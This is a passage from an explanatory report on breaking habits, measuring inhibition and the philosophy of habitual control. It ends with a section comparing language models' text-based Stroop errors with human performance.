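He could also make an *if-then plan*, which psychologists call an implementation intention: "If I see the biscuit jar, then I will pour a glass of water." *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes two processes that might make such plans work. The situation in the "if" part comes to mind more readily, so the person is more likely to notice it, and it becomes strongly associated with the action in the "then" part. Some researchers call the result an "instant habit". *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* points out that the idea of an instant habit challenges the usual view that habits require repetition.

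A plan might also help people remember a goal at the right moment. Someone may be highly motivated when he talks to a nutritionist but forget his goal by the time he is hungry. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* adds that a new goal doesn't immediately change the old habit. In a meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, if-then plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations on average. But this figure covers goals in general, many of which don't require breaking a habit.

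Finally, he could *make the outcome matter again*, for example by recording how many afternoons he gets through without a biscuit. Ceceli and colleagues gave students a score and a bonus before reversing the traffic-light colours, reasoning that a stronger connection between the response and its outcome would bring behaviour back under the control of the goal. But the students' improvement doesn't mean that their association between green and "go" had weakened. *Leveraging cognitive neuroscience for making and breaking real-world habits* (Buabang, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) describes habit as a balance between a stimulus-driven system and a goal-directed one. On that view, motivation can shift the balance towards the goal-directed system without weakening the habit.

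### If-then plans against snacking

Edgren and colleagues tested several of these methods on people's existing habits. They recruited 313 adults who habitually ate unhealthy snacks at home and wanted to cut down. In the first week, participants identified a situation that led them to snack, such as an afternoon coffee break. A phone app then randomly assigned each of them to one of seven groups.

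Six groups made if-then plans. Two planned to replace the snack with something else, two planned to resist the impulse, for example by talking themselves out of it, and two planned to make snacks unavailable. One group in each pair also received a congratulatory message and a point whenever they reported meeting their cue without snacking. The seventh group made no plan, and the researchers told them not to try to break the habit.

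Every evening for the next 12 weeks, participants rated how automatic their snacking was on a scale from 0 to 4. The average score started at 2.63. In the first week, it fell by about 0.07 points a day among people with plans and 0.03 a day among those without (*p* = .007).

By the end, the groups were much closer. After adjustment for their starting scores, people with plans averaged 1.49 and those without averaged 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = .124). There was no reliable evidence that one type of plan worked better than another or that the rewards helped. Edgren and colleagues had enough participants to detect a difference of half a point, so a large lasting benefit from being assigned to make a plan is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

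The control group improved even though it wasn't expected to. Its members had joined a study about reducing snacks, and reporting on a habit every evening may have made them notice it more. Some of the drop may also be a statistical effect, because the researchers admitted only people who scored above the middle of the scale, and unusually high scores tend to fall when people answer the same questions again.

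Participants often didn't follow the procedure. About 35% of the plans didn't match the assigned strategy, and many people used several strategies. On average, participants reported encountering their cue fewer than nine times in 12 weeks, so those in the reward groups received few rewards. Only 178 people provided ratings in the final week, and the researchers used the last available score for the rest. The trial is therefore a reasonable test of asking people to make a plan through an app, but a weak test of carrying out that plan every time.

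It does provide a small clue about whether overriding weakens a habit. On days when people met their cue and avoided snacking, they rated the habit as slightly less automatic (*r* = −0.13). The relationship was weak in the first half of the intervention (*r* = −0.15) and close to zero in the second (*r* = −0.03). The causation could also run the other way, because a weaker habit is easier to override. And someone who resisted a snack may rate the habit as less automatic that evening simply because she had to think about it.

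### Training a competing response

Treatments for tics are a more intensive test of attaching a new response. Tics are sudden, repeated movements or sounds, such as blinking or throat clearing. *A Comprehensive Review of Tic Disorders in Children* describes *habit-reversal therapy*, in which people first learn to notice the early signs of a tic and then practise a *competing response*, a voluntary action that is incompatible with the tic. For example, someone whose head jerks to one side might tense the muscles that pull it the other way.

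In 2010, Piacentini and colleagues published a randomised trial of a treatment based on this method with 126 children aged 9 to 17. Over ten weeks, 61 children had eight sessions of behaviour therapy, and the other 65 had supportive therapy and education about tics. The assessors did not know which treatment each child had received.

| | Behaviour therapy | Supportive therapy and education |
|---|---|---|
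| Tic severity before treatment (0–50) | 24.7 | 24.6 |
| Tic severity after treatment | 17.1 | 21.1 |
| Children rated much or very much improved | 52.5% | 18.5% |

This is a substantial benefit, and the comparison group makes it unlikely that a therapist's attention was the only cause. Among the children who had responded to behaviour therapy and whom the researchers could still assess, 87% were still benefiting six months later. But responders had also received three monthly booster sessions, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit would last without further practice. Some children did not improve, according to *Behavioral intervention effectively controls tics in many children with Tourette syndrome*, an announcement by the US National Institute of Mental Health.

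The trial tested a whole package, so it can't show that the competing response was the part that worked. Another treatment, *exposure and response prevention*, trains people to hold back their tics for long periods without replacing them. *European clinical guidelines for Tourette syndrome and other tic disorders* summarises a 2004 trial by Verdellen and colleagues that compared this treatment with habit reversal in 43 people. Tic severity fell from 24.1 to 19.7 with habit reversal and from 26.2 to 17.6 with exposure and response prevention, but the difference between treatments was not significant. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference, and the exposure group had more than twice as many hours of treatment. *Emerging therapies and recent advances for Tourette syndrome* reports a larger trial of online exposure and response prevention, in which 47% of young people responded,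 compared with 29% of those who received only education. Practice at holding back a response therefore seems to help even without a replacement action.

But tics are an imperfect example of habit. They are symptoms of a neurological condition that begins in childhood, and people don't have to learn them by repeating an action in a particular situation. Many people feel an uncomfortable urge before a tic. If the tic relieves that urge, it gives the person something they want at that moment, which a habit need not do. Treatment might then work because people get used to the urge, without changing a link between a situation and a response. The trials are good evidence that people can learn to make an unwanted movement less often, but only indirect evidence about habits such as snacking or driving home.

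### When does practice at overriding weaken a habit?

Overriding is most likely to weaken a habit when the person repeatedly meets the usual cue and does something else. *Habit degradation of health-risk behaviours in daily life* concludes that not performing the habit when the cue appears is central to weakening it. The new response should be the same each time the cue appears, as in Shiffrin and Schneider's consistent mapping. It should also be worthwhile, because otherwise the person has little reason to continue once her initial motivation fades.

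If the driver buys fish only on Fridays, she takes the new turning once a week and the old one on the other four working days, so she keeps practising the habit she wants to override. She also has to make different turns at the same junction on different days, as in varied mapping. She may get better at remembering the fish on Fridays, but there is little reason to expect her habit of taking the road home to weaken.

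If she moves house and the new route home uses the same turning as the fish store, she can take it every evening. The new turn should then become automatic and need less and less control. To make it reliable, she should practise it when she is likely to slip, including when she is tired or talking to a passenger. Even then, her old habit may survive. In the mice that suddenly stopped responding habitually, the habit disappeared from behaviour faster than we would expect an animal to unlearn it.

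Correct turns alone would not show whether her old habit had weakened, so an experimenter could test her after a few months away, or make her choose too quickly to replace the first response she prepared. If she still started to turn towards her old house in either test, practice would have given the new route an advantage without erasing the old one.

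## Is this one ability, and can it be trained?

A driver who remembers to stop for the fish, a man who leaves the biscuit jar alone and a child who waits her turn all seem to show self-control, and they may be using the same ability. If they are, people who are good at overriding one kind of automatic action should be good at overriding others. For example, someone who can name the ink colours of words with little interference from the words themselves should also find it easy to look away from a sudden target and to cancel a key press. Practising one of these tasks might then improve self-control in general.

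### What the tasks have in common

In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) gave 137 students nine tasks. Three of them (the Stroop task, an antisaccade task and the stop-signal task) measured *inhibition*, the ability to hold back a dominant response. Three measured *shifting* between tasks, such as adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next. The other three measured *updating* of memory. In one of these, students repeated the last four letters of a list as it grew.

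The correlations between the inhibition tasks were only 0.18 to 0.20, so scores on one task accounted for at most 4% of the variation in scores on another. This doesn't rule out a shared ability, because each task also depends on other skills. A student may do badly on the Stroop task because she is slow to speak, or on the antisaccade task because she can't identify an arrow that appears for 150 milliseconds. Miyake and colleagues also weakened the stop-signal score by counting failures to stop instead of estimating the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT). They timed the signal by each student's speed in an earlier block, so a student who then slowed down would have looked better at stopping, although the experimenter reminded slow students to speed up.

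To get around the differences between tasks, Miyake and colleagues used *factor analysis*, which estimates an underlying ability, or factor, from what several tasks share. They compared three models: one general ability, three unrelated abilities, and three related abilities. The last fitted best, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 between the factors. However, the evidence for separating inhibition from updating was weak. The correlation between them could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.30 to 0.96, and a model that merged them fitted only just significantly worse.

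The inhibition factor predicted performance on a different kind of problem, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where people move disks between pegs and often have to move a disk away from where it must end up. Students with better inhibition needed fewer moves. But in the Wisconsin card sorting task, shifting predicted who would keep following an old rule, and inhibition added almost nothing to that prediction. The rule changed after only eight correct sorts in a row, probably too few to create a strong response that students would have to hold back.

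Friedman and Miyake later changed the model to include one factor that contributes to every task, plus one specific to the shifting tasks and another specific to the updating tasks. Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015), in *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, report that the common factor fully accounted for individual differences in inhibition in two independent samples, so there was no separate inhibition factor. They interpret the common factor as the ability to keep a goal active and use it to bias other processing, which is very close to Miller and Cohen's task signal.

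The brain may still have a separate process for inhibition, because factor analysis detects only the ways in which people differ. If every car had identical brakes, stopping distances would depend on how alert the drivers were, and a statistician who studied those distances would find no "brake factor". Similarly, everyone might have an equally good mechanism for cancelling actions but differ in how well they remember to use it. Miyake and colleagues wrote that their results fitted either suppression of the dominant response or a boost to the weaker one.

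Researchers also disagree about what the common factor is. *The common factor of executive functions* (2024) argues that this factor measures only how fast people take in information. A fast person would then do well in the Stroop task for the same reason she does well in tasks with no habit to override. Not all samples produce the same factors, either. Karr and colleagues (2018), in *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, reviewed 46 samples with 9,756 people and found that the most often accepted model varied with participants' age.

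### A strong effect that ranks people poorly

The Stroop effect appears in almost everybody, and in one large project every laboratory that tried to reproduce it succeeded. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that the consistency that makes an effect easy to reproduce can also make it less reliable for measuring differences between people. Experimenters want an effect to be about the same size in everyone, because variation between people makes the average less certain. But a test of who has more self-control is only useful if people's scores differ and they keep roughly the same rank when they repeat it.

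These invented response times, in milliseconds, show how a task can succeed at one and fail at the other:

| Person | Matching, conflicting (first test) | Interference | Matching, conflicting (second test) | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 600, 690 | 90 | 605, 715 | 110 |
| Gus | 650, 750 | 100 | 655, 740 | 85 |
| Hana | 700, 815 | 115 | 695, 800 | 105 |
| Ivo | 750, 845 | 95 | 745, 845 | 100 |

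Everyone shows interference in both tests, with an average of 100 milliseconds each time, and the ranking from fastest to slowest stays the same. But Fay goes from the least interference to the most, although none of her times changed by more than 25 milliseconds. Subtracting one time from the other removes the large, stable differences in people's overall speed and leaves small differences that random error can easily reverse.

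Hedge and colleagues measure reliability as a proportion of variance:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Suppose that people's true response times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, that each measured time has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and that nobody improves between sessions. The reliability of a response time is then 100² ÷ (100² + 20²), or 0.96. Interference is the difference between two response times, so its measurement contains the errors of both. If people's true interference has a standard deviation of only 20 milliseconds, its reliability is 20² ÷ (20² + 20² + 20²), or 0.33.

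Hedge and colleagues tested about 100 students in two groups and repeated the tests three weeks later. Researchers usually call a reliability of 0.6 good and 0.8 excellent.

| Measure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: time for conflicting words | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Stroop: extra time compared with matching words | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Flanker task: extra time for incompatible displays | 0.40 | 0.57 |
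| SSRT, by the integration method | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Wrong presses in a go/no-go task | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Five scales of an impulsivity questionnaire | 0.70–0.87 | 0.73–0.89 |

The Stroop score is fairly consistent between sessions, though this took 720 trials per person in each session. SSRT is much less consistent. Hedge and colleagues suspect that some students in the first group slowed down to wait for the stop signal in one session but not in the other.

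Unreliable scores also hide relationships between tasks. A formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 gives the size of the problem:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one task × reliability of the other)

With the first group's reliabilities, the Stroop score and SSRT would correlate at only about √(0.60 × 0.36) = 0.46 even if both measured the same ability. Low correlations are therefore weaker evidence against a general ability than they seem.

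But poor reliability can't explain all the weak correlations between tasks. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of −0.06 between the Stroop score and SSRT, and correcting for unreliability can't make that evidence of a shared ability. By contrast, SSRT correlated at 0.52 with wrong presses in the go/no-go task, and at an estimated 0.90 after correction. People who are good at withholding a key press in one task therefore seem to be good at it in the other, but this has little to do with their Stroop scores.

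### Would better tests reveal a common ability?

A fairer test would use tasks that rank people consistently. In *Should we stop thinking about inhibition?*, Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018) gave young and older adults 11 established tasks, including the antisaccade, stop-signal, Stroop and flanker tasks. The scores were reliable in both age groups but correlated only weakly with one another. The best model had one factor for stopping dominant responses and another for ignoring distractions, but these explained little of the variation in scores. Older adults did worse than young adults on the first factor and better on the second, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in inhibition. Rey-Mermet and colleagues question whether inhibition is a meaningful way to describe differences between people.

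The standard tasks may still be the wrong ones, since psychologists designed them to produce the same effect in everyone. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) describes new versions that encourage people to process the conflicting information. Over five experiments, a flanker task and a task that combined Stroop conflict with conflict over stimulus position each gave reliable scores in fewer than 100 trials. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) reports tests of more than 250 people over several days. Reliability rose with the number of trials, and some abilities may need more than one session to measure.

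These improvements make a general ability easier to find if it exists, but they don't show that it does. Scores on the flanker and stop-signal tasks can each be stable yet unrelated to each other. Combining two kinds of conflict in one task might even hide the difference between them. The decisive test would give many people several improved tasks and check whether the correlations rise, including those between tasks that require choosing another response and tasks that require doing nothing. It should also include equally demanding tasks without a dominant response, because otherwise a common factor might reflect speed or motivation.

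### Training children to stop

If the stop-signal task exercises a general ability, children who practise it should improve at other things that need self-control. Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues (2024) tested this in a randomised trial of 235 children aged 6 to 13 from London schools, reported in *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains*. For eight weeks, the children played a computer game whose difficulty adjusted to their performance. One group practised stopping when a signal appeared. The other played the same game with the same pictures but practised responding quickly, and had to respond to the signal too. Both groups completed about 17 sessions on average and were equally motivated.

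| Measure | Group | Before | After training | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful stops | Stopping | 56% | 62% | 61% |
| | Speed | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| Time to respond when there was no stop signal | Stopping | 591 ms | 651 ms | 675 ms |
| | Speed | 580 ms | 545 ms | 604 ms |
| Choices of a delayed reward | Stopping | 39% | 48% | 66% |
| | Speed | 39% | 44% | 64% |

The children who practised stopping stopped more often, and the gain lasted a year. They also became slower to respond, so they may have succeeded partly by waiting. Waiting probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because their SSRTs also shortened over the weeks of training. In other tests of control, they also responded more slowly but didn't make reliably fewer errors.

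In the rows for delayed rewards, the trained children's figure rose from 39% to 66%, but children who had practised speed improved almost as much, probably because both groups were a year older. Without this second group, the training would seem to have made children much more patient.

Ganesan and colleagues found no reliable benefit for schoolwork, reasoning, creativity, mental health or decisions about sharing and fairness. Children became more apathetic after the COVID-19 lockdown, and training in stopping did not protect them. The children whose stopping improved most did not tend to improve more in other areas either. The researchers also used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The schoolwork results were about six times as likely if training made no difference as if it did, and the ratios for most other outcomes were similar.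 The evidence against an effect on creativity was weaker, at about two to one. The data on activity in the right inferior frontal cortex favoured neither possibility. That part of the trial was also smaller, since the researchers scanned only about 140 children before training.

An earlier trial seems to conflict with this. In *Examining mechanisms of childhood cognitive control*, children spent six weeks practising either stopping, monitoring their surroundings for relevant signals, or responding quickly. Only stopping practice improved their scores on several measures of cognitive control. But this is a more modest result than better schoolwork or mental health. The two findings can both be right if children learn a way of handling tests of control, such as waiting a little longer, that is of little use elsewhere.

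More training might work, or training might help other children. Most families in Ganesan and colleagues' trial were better off than average, and children with a diagnosed neurodevelopmental condition could not take part. The trial also didn't try to change a habit, such as taking biscuits from the jar. The children only practised stopping in a game. Ganesan and colleagues suggest training motivation instead. In other research, rewarding people for effort made them more willing to choose difficult problems in new tasks. Training motivation would fit the theory that control depends on its expected value, but nobody had tested this approach in children at the time of the trial.

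### From test scores to daily life and diagnosis

Before training, children with better overall scores for cognitive control also chose delayed rewards more often, did better at school and had fewer behavioural problems. These relationships were weak. The link with delayed rewards corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, so the score would poorly predict how patient a particular child is. The relationships may have other causes, such as a calmer home or faster thinking. The failure of training doesn't prove that they do, because practice improved stopping without clearly improving the broader ability that the overall score was meant to measure.

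A single SSRT is even less informative about an individual adult. The typical error in Hedge and colleagues' second group was 35 milliseconds, so someone who scores 220 could easily have a true value of 190 or 250. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show how well the driver remembers the fish or notices the turning. A record of how often she has missed the turning would probably better predict whether she'll miss it on her next journey.

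Comparisons between groups are safer, because random errors partly cancel out in an average. Hedge and colleagues note that an unreliable task can still detect a large difference between groups. But *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) criticises researchers who infer that reliability doesn't matter for such comparisons. Random error spreads out the scores within each group, which makes the difference between groups look smaller. If two groups truly differ by 0.5 standard deviations and the test has a reliability of 0.49, the expected difference is 0.5 × √0.49, or 0.35. A clinical study that finds no difference may therefore have missed a real one.

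When a study does find a difference, its cause can be hard to identify. *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood* notes that people with many disorders have problems with executive functions, and that most clinical research relies on single tasks. A poor score on one task can't identify a particular disorder. Slow stopping can have several causes, and researchers need several tasks to tell them apart. Likewise, a clinician could not diagnose an individual from the average difference in brain rhythms between people with and without obsessive-compulsive disorder.

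## Is a habit under control when nobody overrides it?

On an ordinary evening, the driver takes her usual road home without deciding to turn at the junction, and she has no reason to stop herself. Even if her mind is on tomorrow's meeting, she would describe the drive as something she did rather than something that happened to her. The experiments so far concern the exceptions, where a habit conflicts with a goal. They don't explain in what sense she controls her habit when there is no conflict.

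In *Habits in action*, the philosopher Bill Pollard (2002) contrasts habits with reflexes. Nobody blames a patient whose leg kicks when a doctor taps her knee, because she can't prevent it. But people blame a British driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry in Calais, even though he is following a habit. Many philosophers would define an action as something a person intends or does for a reason. Pollard doubts that this definition fits habits, because someone who acts automatically has neither deliberated nor tried to do anything in particular.

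### The coasting driver

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt describes a car rolling downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never touch the wheel or the brakes. Frankfurt thinks the driver is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively. Whether he is guiding it depends on what he would do if something went wrong, not on what set the car in motion. Frankfurt contrasts this with a pupil that widens as the light fades, an example Carter summarises. The movement serves a purpose, but the person doesn't guide it.

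Pollard applies this idea to habits. He says that a person has *rational intervention control* over her behaviour if she can notice when there is good reason to intervene and can then intervene appropriately. On his habitual walk to work, for example, he might make minor interventions, such as going round a crowd or waiting longer than usual for the traffic, while still following his habit. He could also abandon the walk altogether if floods had closed his workplace or if he simply wanted a change. Because he has this control, the walk is his own action even on days when he has no reason to change anything.

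### When noticing or stopping fails

Suppose the driver is absorbed in the radio and misses the turning for the fish store. She could easily have turned the wheel, but she didn't notice that she needed to. Pollard would call this negligence if she was capable of noticing. She therefore had intervention control over her slip of action, odd as that sounds, because Pollard's control is a capacity, and people can have a capacity without using it. Cognitive control, however, has no effect unless she exercises it.

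It is harder to say what she was capable of noticing. If thick fog had hidden the junction, she could fairly say she had no chance. If the junction was in plain view but nothing reminded her of the fish, it is less clear whether she had a chance. Frankfurt's driver is presumably watching the road and so is ready to act, while the driver listening to the radio is able to act but hardly ready.

Pollard counts it as a compulsion, not an action, when someone knows that her hands are clean but can't stop washing them. His test, adapted from the philosopher Peter Strawson, is whether it would make sense to feel resentment or gratitude towards the person. We may resent a smoker, but much less once we learn that he has tried patches, gum and hypnosis and still can't give up, though he may still be responsible for whether he looks for help. The test works best when we already know what someone is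 able to do, because a person who can't stop may behave exactly like one who hasn't tried hard enough. Pollard admits that his own nail-biting is close to the borderline.

A person can also notice an action before it ends and want to stop it, but too late to cancel it. Pollard suggests that an action lasts as long as the person has intervention control over it. If so, the last few hundredths of a second of a key press are not part of the action, which is hard to believe. It seems better to say that the whole press was her action because she could have stopped it earlier. The compulsive hand-washer may never have had that chance.

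### Able now, or able in general?

A general ability to intervene is not enough for control. A man under anaesthetic still has the general ability to brake, but he isn't in control of a car. But if control required the ability to stop at every instant, nobody would control the end of a key press, when it is too late to stop. *Agentially Controlled Action*, a paper on these theories, quotes a condition by the philosopher Levy that is close to the stricter view. It requires the person to have both the capacity and the opportunity, at that time, to stop or continue intentionally.

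The stop-signal task shows why this is difficult to apply. In the invented example of the race model, Dana stops on 60% of trials at one of the delays. On a trial where she failed, she had the general ability to stop and the signal gave her an opportunity, but her response happened to be too fast. An experiment can estimate how likely she is to stop on trials of that kind, but it can't determine whether she could have stopped on that one.

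A more workable requirement is that the person has a reasonable chance of noticing the habitual action and stopping it in time to make a difference. Control then comes in degrees, and how much we expect can depend on the stakes. We expect a driver to be more vigilant near a school than when the worst likely outcome is that she forgets some fish.

The driver may also be responsible for having the habit. Pollard points out that people can choose to practise some habits and retrain others, though retraining may take great perseverance and doesn't always work. If the driver knows she keeps missing the turning, she can leave a note on the dashboard. Her inability to catch herself at the junction then matters less, because she could have prepared for it.

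John Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a driving lesson to question whether responsibility requires the ability to change what happens. Sally steers the car to the right, while an instructor with a second set of controls is ready to turn it right if she tries to go anywhere else. The car will go right whatever she does, yet she seems responsible for the turn. Frankfurt had used similar cases in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible without having an alternative. Ezio Di Nucci argues that this conflicts with Frankfurt's later account of guidance.

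Pollard replies that the instructor shares the responsibility, and that a person isn't acting out of habit when an outsider is ready to take over, because the circumstances aren't normal. The second reply is weak, because a learner could take the same route with the same instructor until it became routine. But the example doesn't refute his main claim, which requires only that people who have intervention control are responsible. At most, the example shows that people can be responsible without it.

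### The problem of breathing

Breathing is a more serious difficulty. *Agentially Controlled Action* points out that the brainstem normally regulates breathing automatically by monitoring the blood. But a person can take over at any time, and if she runs short of oxygen, she notices and breathes more deeply. Although she is therefore ready to intervene, like the coasting driver, few people would call ordinary breathing an action, especially during sleep.

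Some defenders of Frankfurt's approach reply that control over breathing is limited, since nobody can hold their breath forever. The paper answers that nobody can keep an arm raised forever either, yet raising an arm is an action. People can also refrain from swallowing for long periods. The objection applies to Pollard too, because he assumed that his control requirement would exclude blinking and so saw no need to require that habits be learned. Adding that requirement would stop blinking and breathing from counting as habits, but it wouldn't explain why the ability to intervene turns learned behaviour into action but not unlearned behaviour.

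The paper proposes instead that people control a movement only if they are influencing it as it unfolds. On this view, the coasting driver is active because he is attending to the car's speed and direction. If he closed his eyes or started thinking about an argument at work, he would lose control of the car.

This distinguishes him from someone who is merely breathing, but it creates a problem for habits, since people often act habitually while thinking about something else. A driver who goes home lost in thought would not be acting. A defender of the view could reply that the driver still pays enough attention to steer round a parked car. She would then control her steering but not which road she takes, which plausibly describes many slips.

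### Small acts of control

The idea that control consists of many small interventions owes much to *The atoms of self-control* by the philosopher Chandra Sripada (*Noûs*, 2021). Sripada starts with *response pulses*, states lasting a fraction of a second that dispose a person to make a simple response, such as looking at a moving object or reading a word. A pulse produces its response unless something intervenes. People intervene with *control actions*, which can inhibit a movement, redirect attention or suppress a memory or thought.

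Sripada argues that self-control consists of skilled sequences of these small acts. He describes a man whose boss has humiliated him in a meeting. Back at his desk, the man keeps noticing his co-workers' voices, replaying the scene and imagining how satisfying it would be to tell his boss off. His anger produces all these pulses. He can return his attention to his work, turn his thoughts elsewhere and hold back the urge to speak, but he has to do so repeatedly because he can't switch off the anger directly.

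Habits have the same limitation. In the Stroop task, people can stop themselves from reading a word aloud, but they can't directly remove their habit of reading, which produces a new pulse on the next trial. In this report's terms, control actions cancel or modify a response without recalibrating the habit. Control actions also help to explain what Pollard's capacity to intervene is. The driver still has this capacity on the way home, even though she may never use it if she has no reason to override her habit.

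Sripada argues that resisting a craving takes the same kind of control as naming ink colours, even though naming a colour takes less than a second and involves little emotion, while resisting a craving can take hours. On this account, cravings and emotions influence what people do largely through streams of response pulses. Someone who wants another crisp may stop her hand, look away from the bag or think about something else, and these are the kinds of acts that laboratory tasks measure. Resisting a craving differs in how many such acts she needs and how well she combines them.

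Sripada predicts that people who do badly on laboratory tasks will also have less self-control in daily life. He cites evidence that people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do worse on several such tasks, but acknowledges that the correlations are modest among people without psychiatric disorders. He suggests that the tasks may be too easy to reveal ordinary differences. Alternatively, daily self-control may depend mostly on choosing the right sequence, which a task with one repeated act can't measure. That explanation would fit the theory but make it harder to test.

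*How is Willpower Possible?* (Sripada, 2012) discusses an older puzzle about willpower. A person who resists her strongest desire seems to want most of all both to act on it and to resist it. Sripada answers that the mind is divided, and that the processes that choose control actions have motives partly separate from the desires they regulate, so she can decide to resist even when the desire is stronger than any other.

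Sripada's account is narrower than everyday talk of self-control. He imagines a smoker who takes a pill that prevents all future cravings, and denies that this is self-control, because the smoker never has to resist anything. *Resolving Two Tensions in (Neo-)Aristotelian Approaches to Self-control* defends a broader view, on which a highly self-controlled person might regularly do what she thinks best without any conflicting desires. The broader view has some appeal for habits, since a driver who has arranged her life so that her habits suit her goals seems to have them under better control than one who struggles against hers at every junction.

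### By whose standard is a habit uncalled for?

Pollard's definition depends on whether there is good reason to intervene, which people can judge by different standards. Suppose the driver has promised her son that she will be home early, and believes on reflection that this matters more than dinner. She sets out for the fish store anyway because she wants to impress her guests. She is absorbed in the radio and takes the road home by mistake, not knowing that a fallen tree has blocked it.

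| Standard | Is the turn for home uncalled for? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her current intention | Yes | She means to buy fish |
| Her considered values | No | She thinks she should keep her promise |
| The facts of the situation | Yes | The road is blocked |

If she had remembered the fish and resisted the habit, she would have done what she intended but not what she thought best. According to *Value-deflationist self-control* (Koi, 2026), most philosophers would not call this self-control, because they think self-control has to serve the option a person values more. Koi argues that self-control only has to bring behaviour into line with an intention when another motive competes with that intention. One of her examples is an injured athlete who has concluded that retiring would be best but still forces herself through painful training.

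A defender of the usual view could say that the athlete must value a life of achievement more than she admits. Koi answers that, with enough imagination, one can redescribe any case in this way. A dieter who refuses cake might secretly value the cake more than the diet, and her refusal would then be the exception.

The intention standard fits the experiments best, because people in a Stroop task only have to intend to name the ink colours, whether or not they think doing so is worthwhile. But the standard is too narrow for judging blame. The British driver in Calais may have no intention about which side of the road to use, but he ought to notice that the other cars are on the right. Nobody would blame the driver heading towards the fallen tree, unless the radio had just announced that the road was closed.

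## Do language models have habits they fail to override?

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts text. Given a piece of text, called the prompt, it calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, until it predicts a huge body of text well. This makes some continuations very likely. If someone asks for a word related to "doctor", for example, the model is far more likely to produce "hospital" than "forest".

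The closest thing to a habit in a language model is a continuation that training has made likely and that persists even when the prompt requires a different one. If a prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" throughout a document and the model still treats "hospital" as a related word, the error resembles a slip of action. Experimenters judge the answer against the prompt, so they don't have to establish whether the model has intentions or values of its own.

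The comparison leaves out much of what researchers measure in people. A model doesn't prepare a movement that it could cancel halfway, and once it has produced a token, it can only add a correction. It also does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it has no reaction time that could reveal conflict behind a correct answer. Researchers have to rely on errors and on the probabilities of different answers.

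Tests of models usually lack outcome devaluation too, because nobody has established which outcomes, if any, a model wants. Giving a model a new instruction in the prompt is more like swapping the keys in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, where people wanted to be correct throughout. Most experimenters also work with finished models, so they can't compare behavior after a little practice with behavior after a lot.

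### A Stroop task made of text

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with public weights in *CogBattery*. The models had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. In the Stroop task, each model received a colour word and a separate label for the word's colour, and had to give the colour on the label and ignore the word. Hou and colleagues compared the results with published data from about 520 people who had done the ordinary tasks.

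| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: correct when word and colour matched | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Stroop: correct when they conflicted | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Stroop: gave the word itself when they conflicted | 37.6% | 4.2% |
| Flanker task: increase in errors with conflict | 12.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Go/no-go: responded when they should have held back | 25.4% | 21.4% |

In about 84% of their errors on conflicting Stroop trials, the models gave the word they should have ignored, so they were not simply guessing. Every family of models gave this word more often than people did.

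These averages combine small and large models, which differed greatly. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict increased errors by only 4.3 percentage points more than it did in people. With so few models, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −3.1 to 14.2 points, so we can't conclude that these larger models are more distractible than people. It's also unclear whether size solves the problem, because interference did not fall reliably with size across all the models.

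In the go/no-go task, the models did not reliably make more errors than people, and the nine larger models made none. This is only weak evidence that they are good at inhibition, because the text version had no time limit and no key to press, which removes much of what makes it hard to withhold a response.

It is also doubtful that the text version of the Stroop task measures a habit. In the original task, people have had more practice reading words than naming colours, but the text version gives the colour as a word too, so there is no obvious reason for training to favour either one. A model that gives the wrong one may have picked out the wrong part of the prompt. It may also have failed to follow the instruction at all. Correct answers on matching trials don't rule this out, because a model that always repeats the word gets all of them right. The results are good evidence that many of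 these models are easily distracted, but much weaker evidence that a habit is responsible.

The comparison with people has its own weaknesses. No people took the text version, and 51 of the 54 models answered without first writing out any reasoning. Hou and colleagues also left out models whose developers keep the weights private, which include many of the most capable systems, so we can learn little from their figures about how those systems would perform.

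We also shouldn't read a model's Stroop score as a measure of a general ability to inhibit responses. Hou and colleagues grouped the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks under cognitive control, and the other tasks under headings such as working memory. They tested whether a model's scores on some tasks in a group helped predict its score on another task in that group. These groups were not reliably better than random ones, and about 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. The variation the scores shared was closely related to model size.

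### Words in coloured ink

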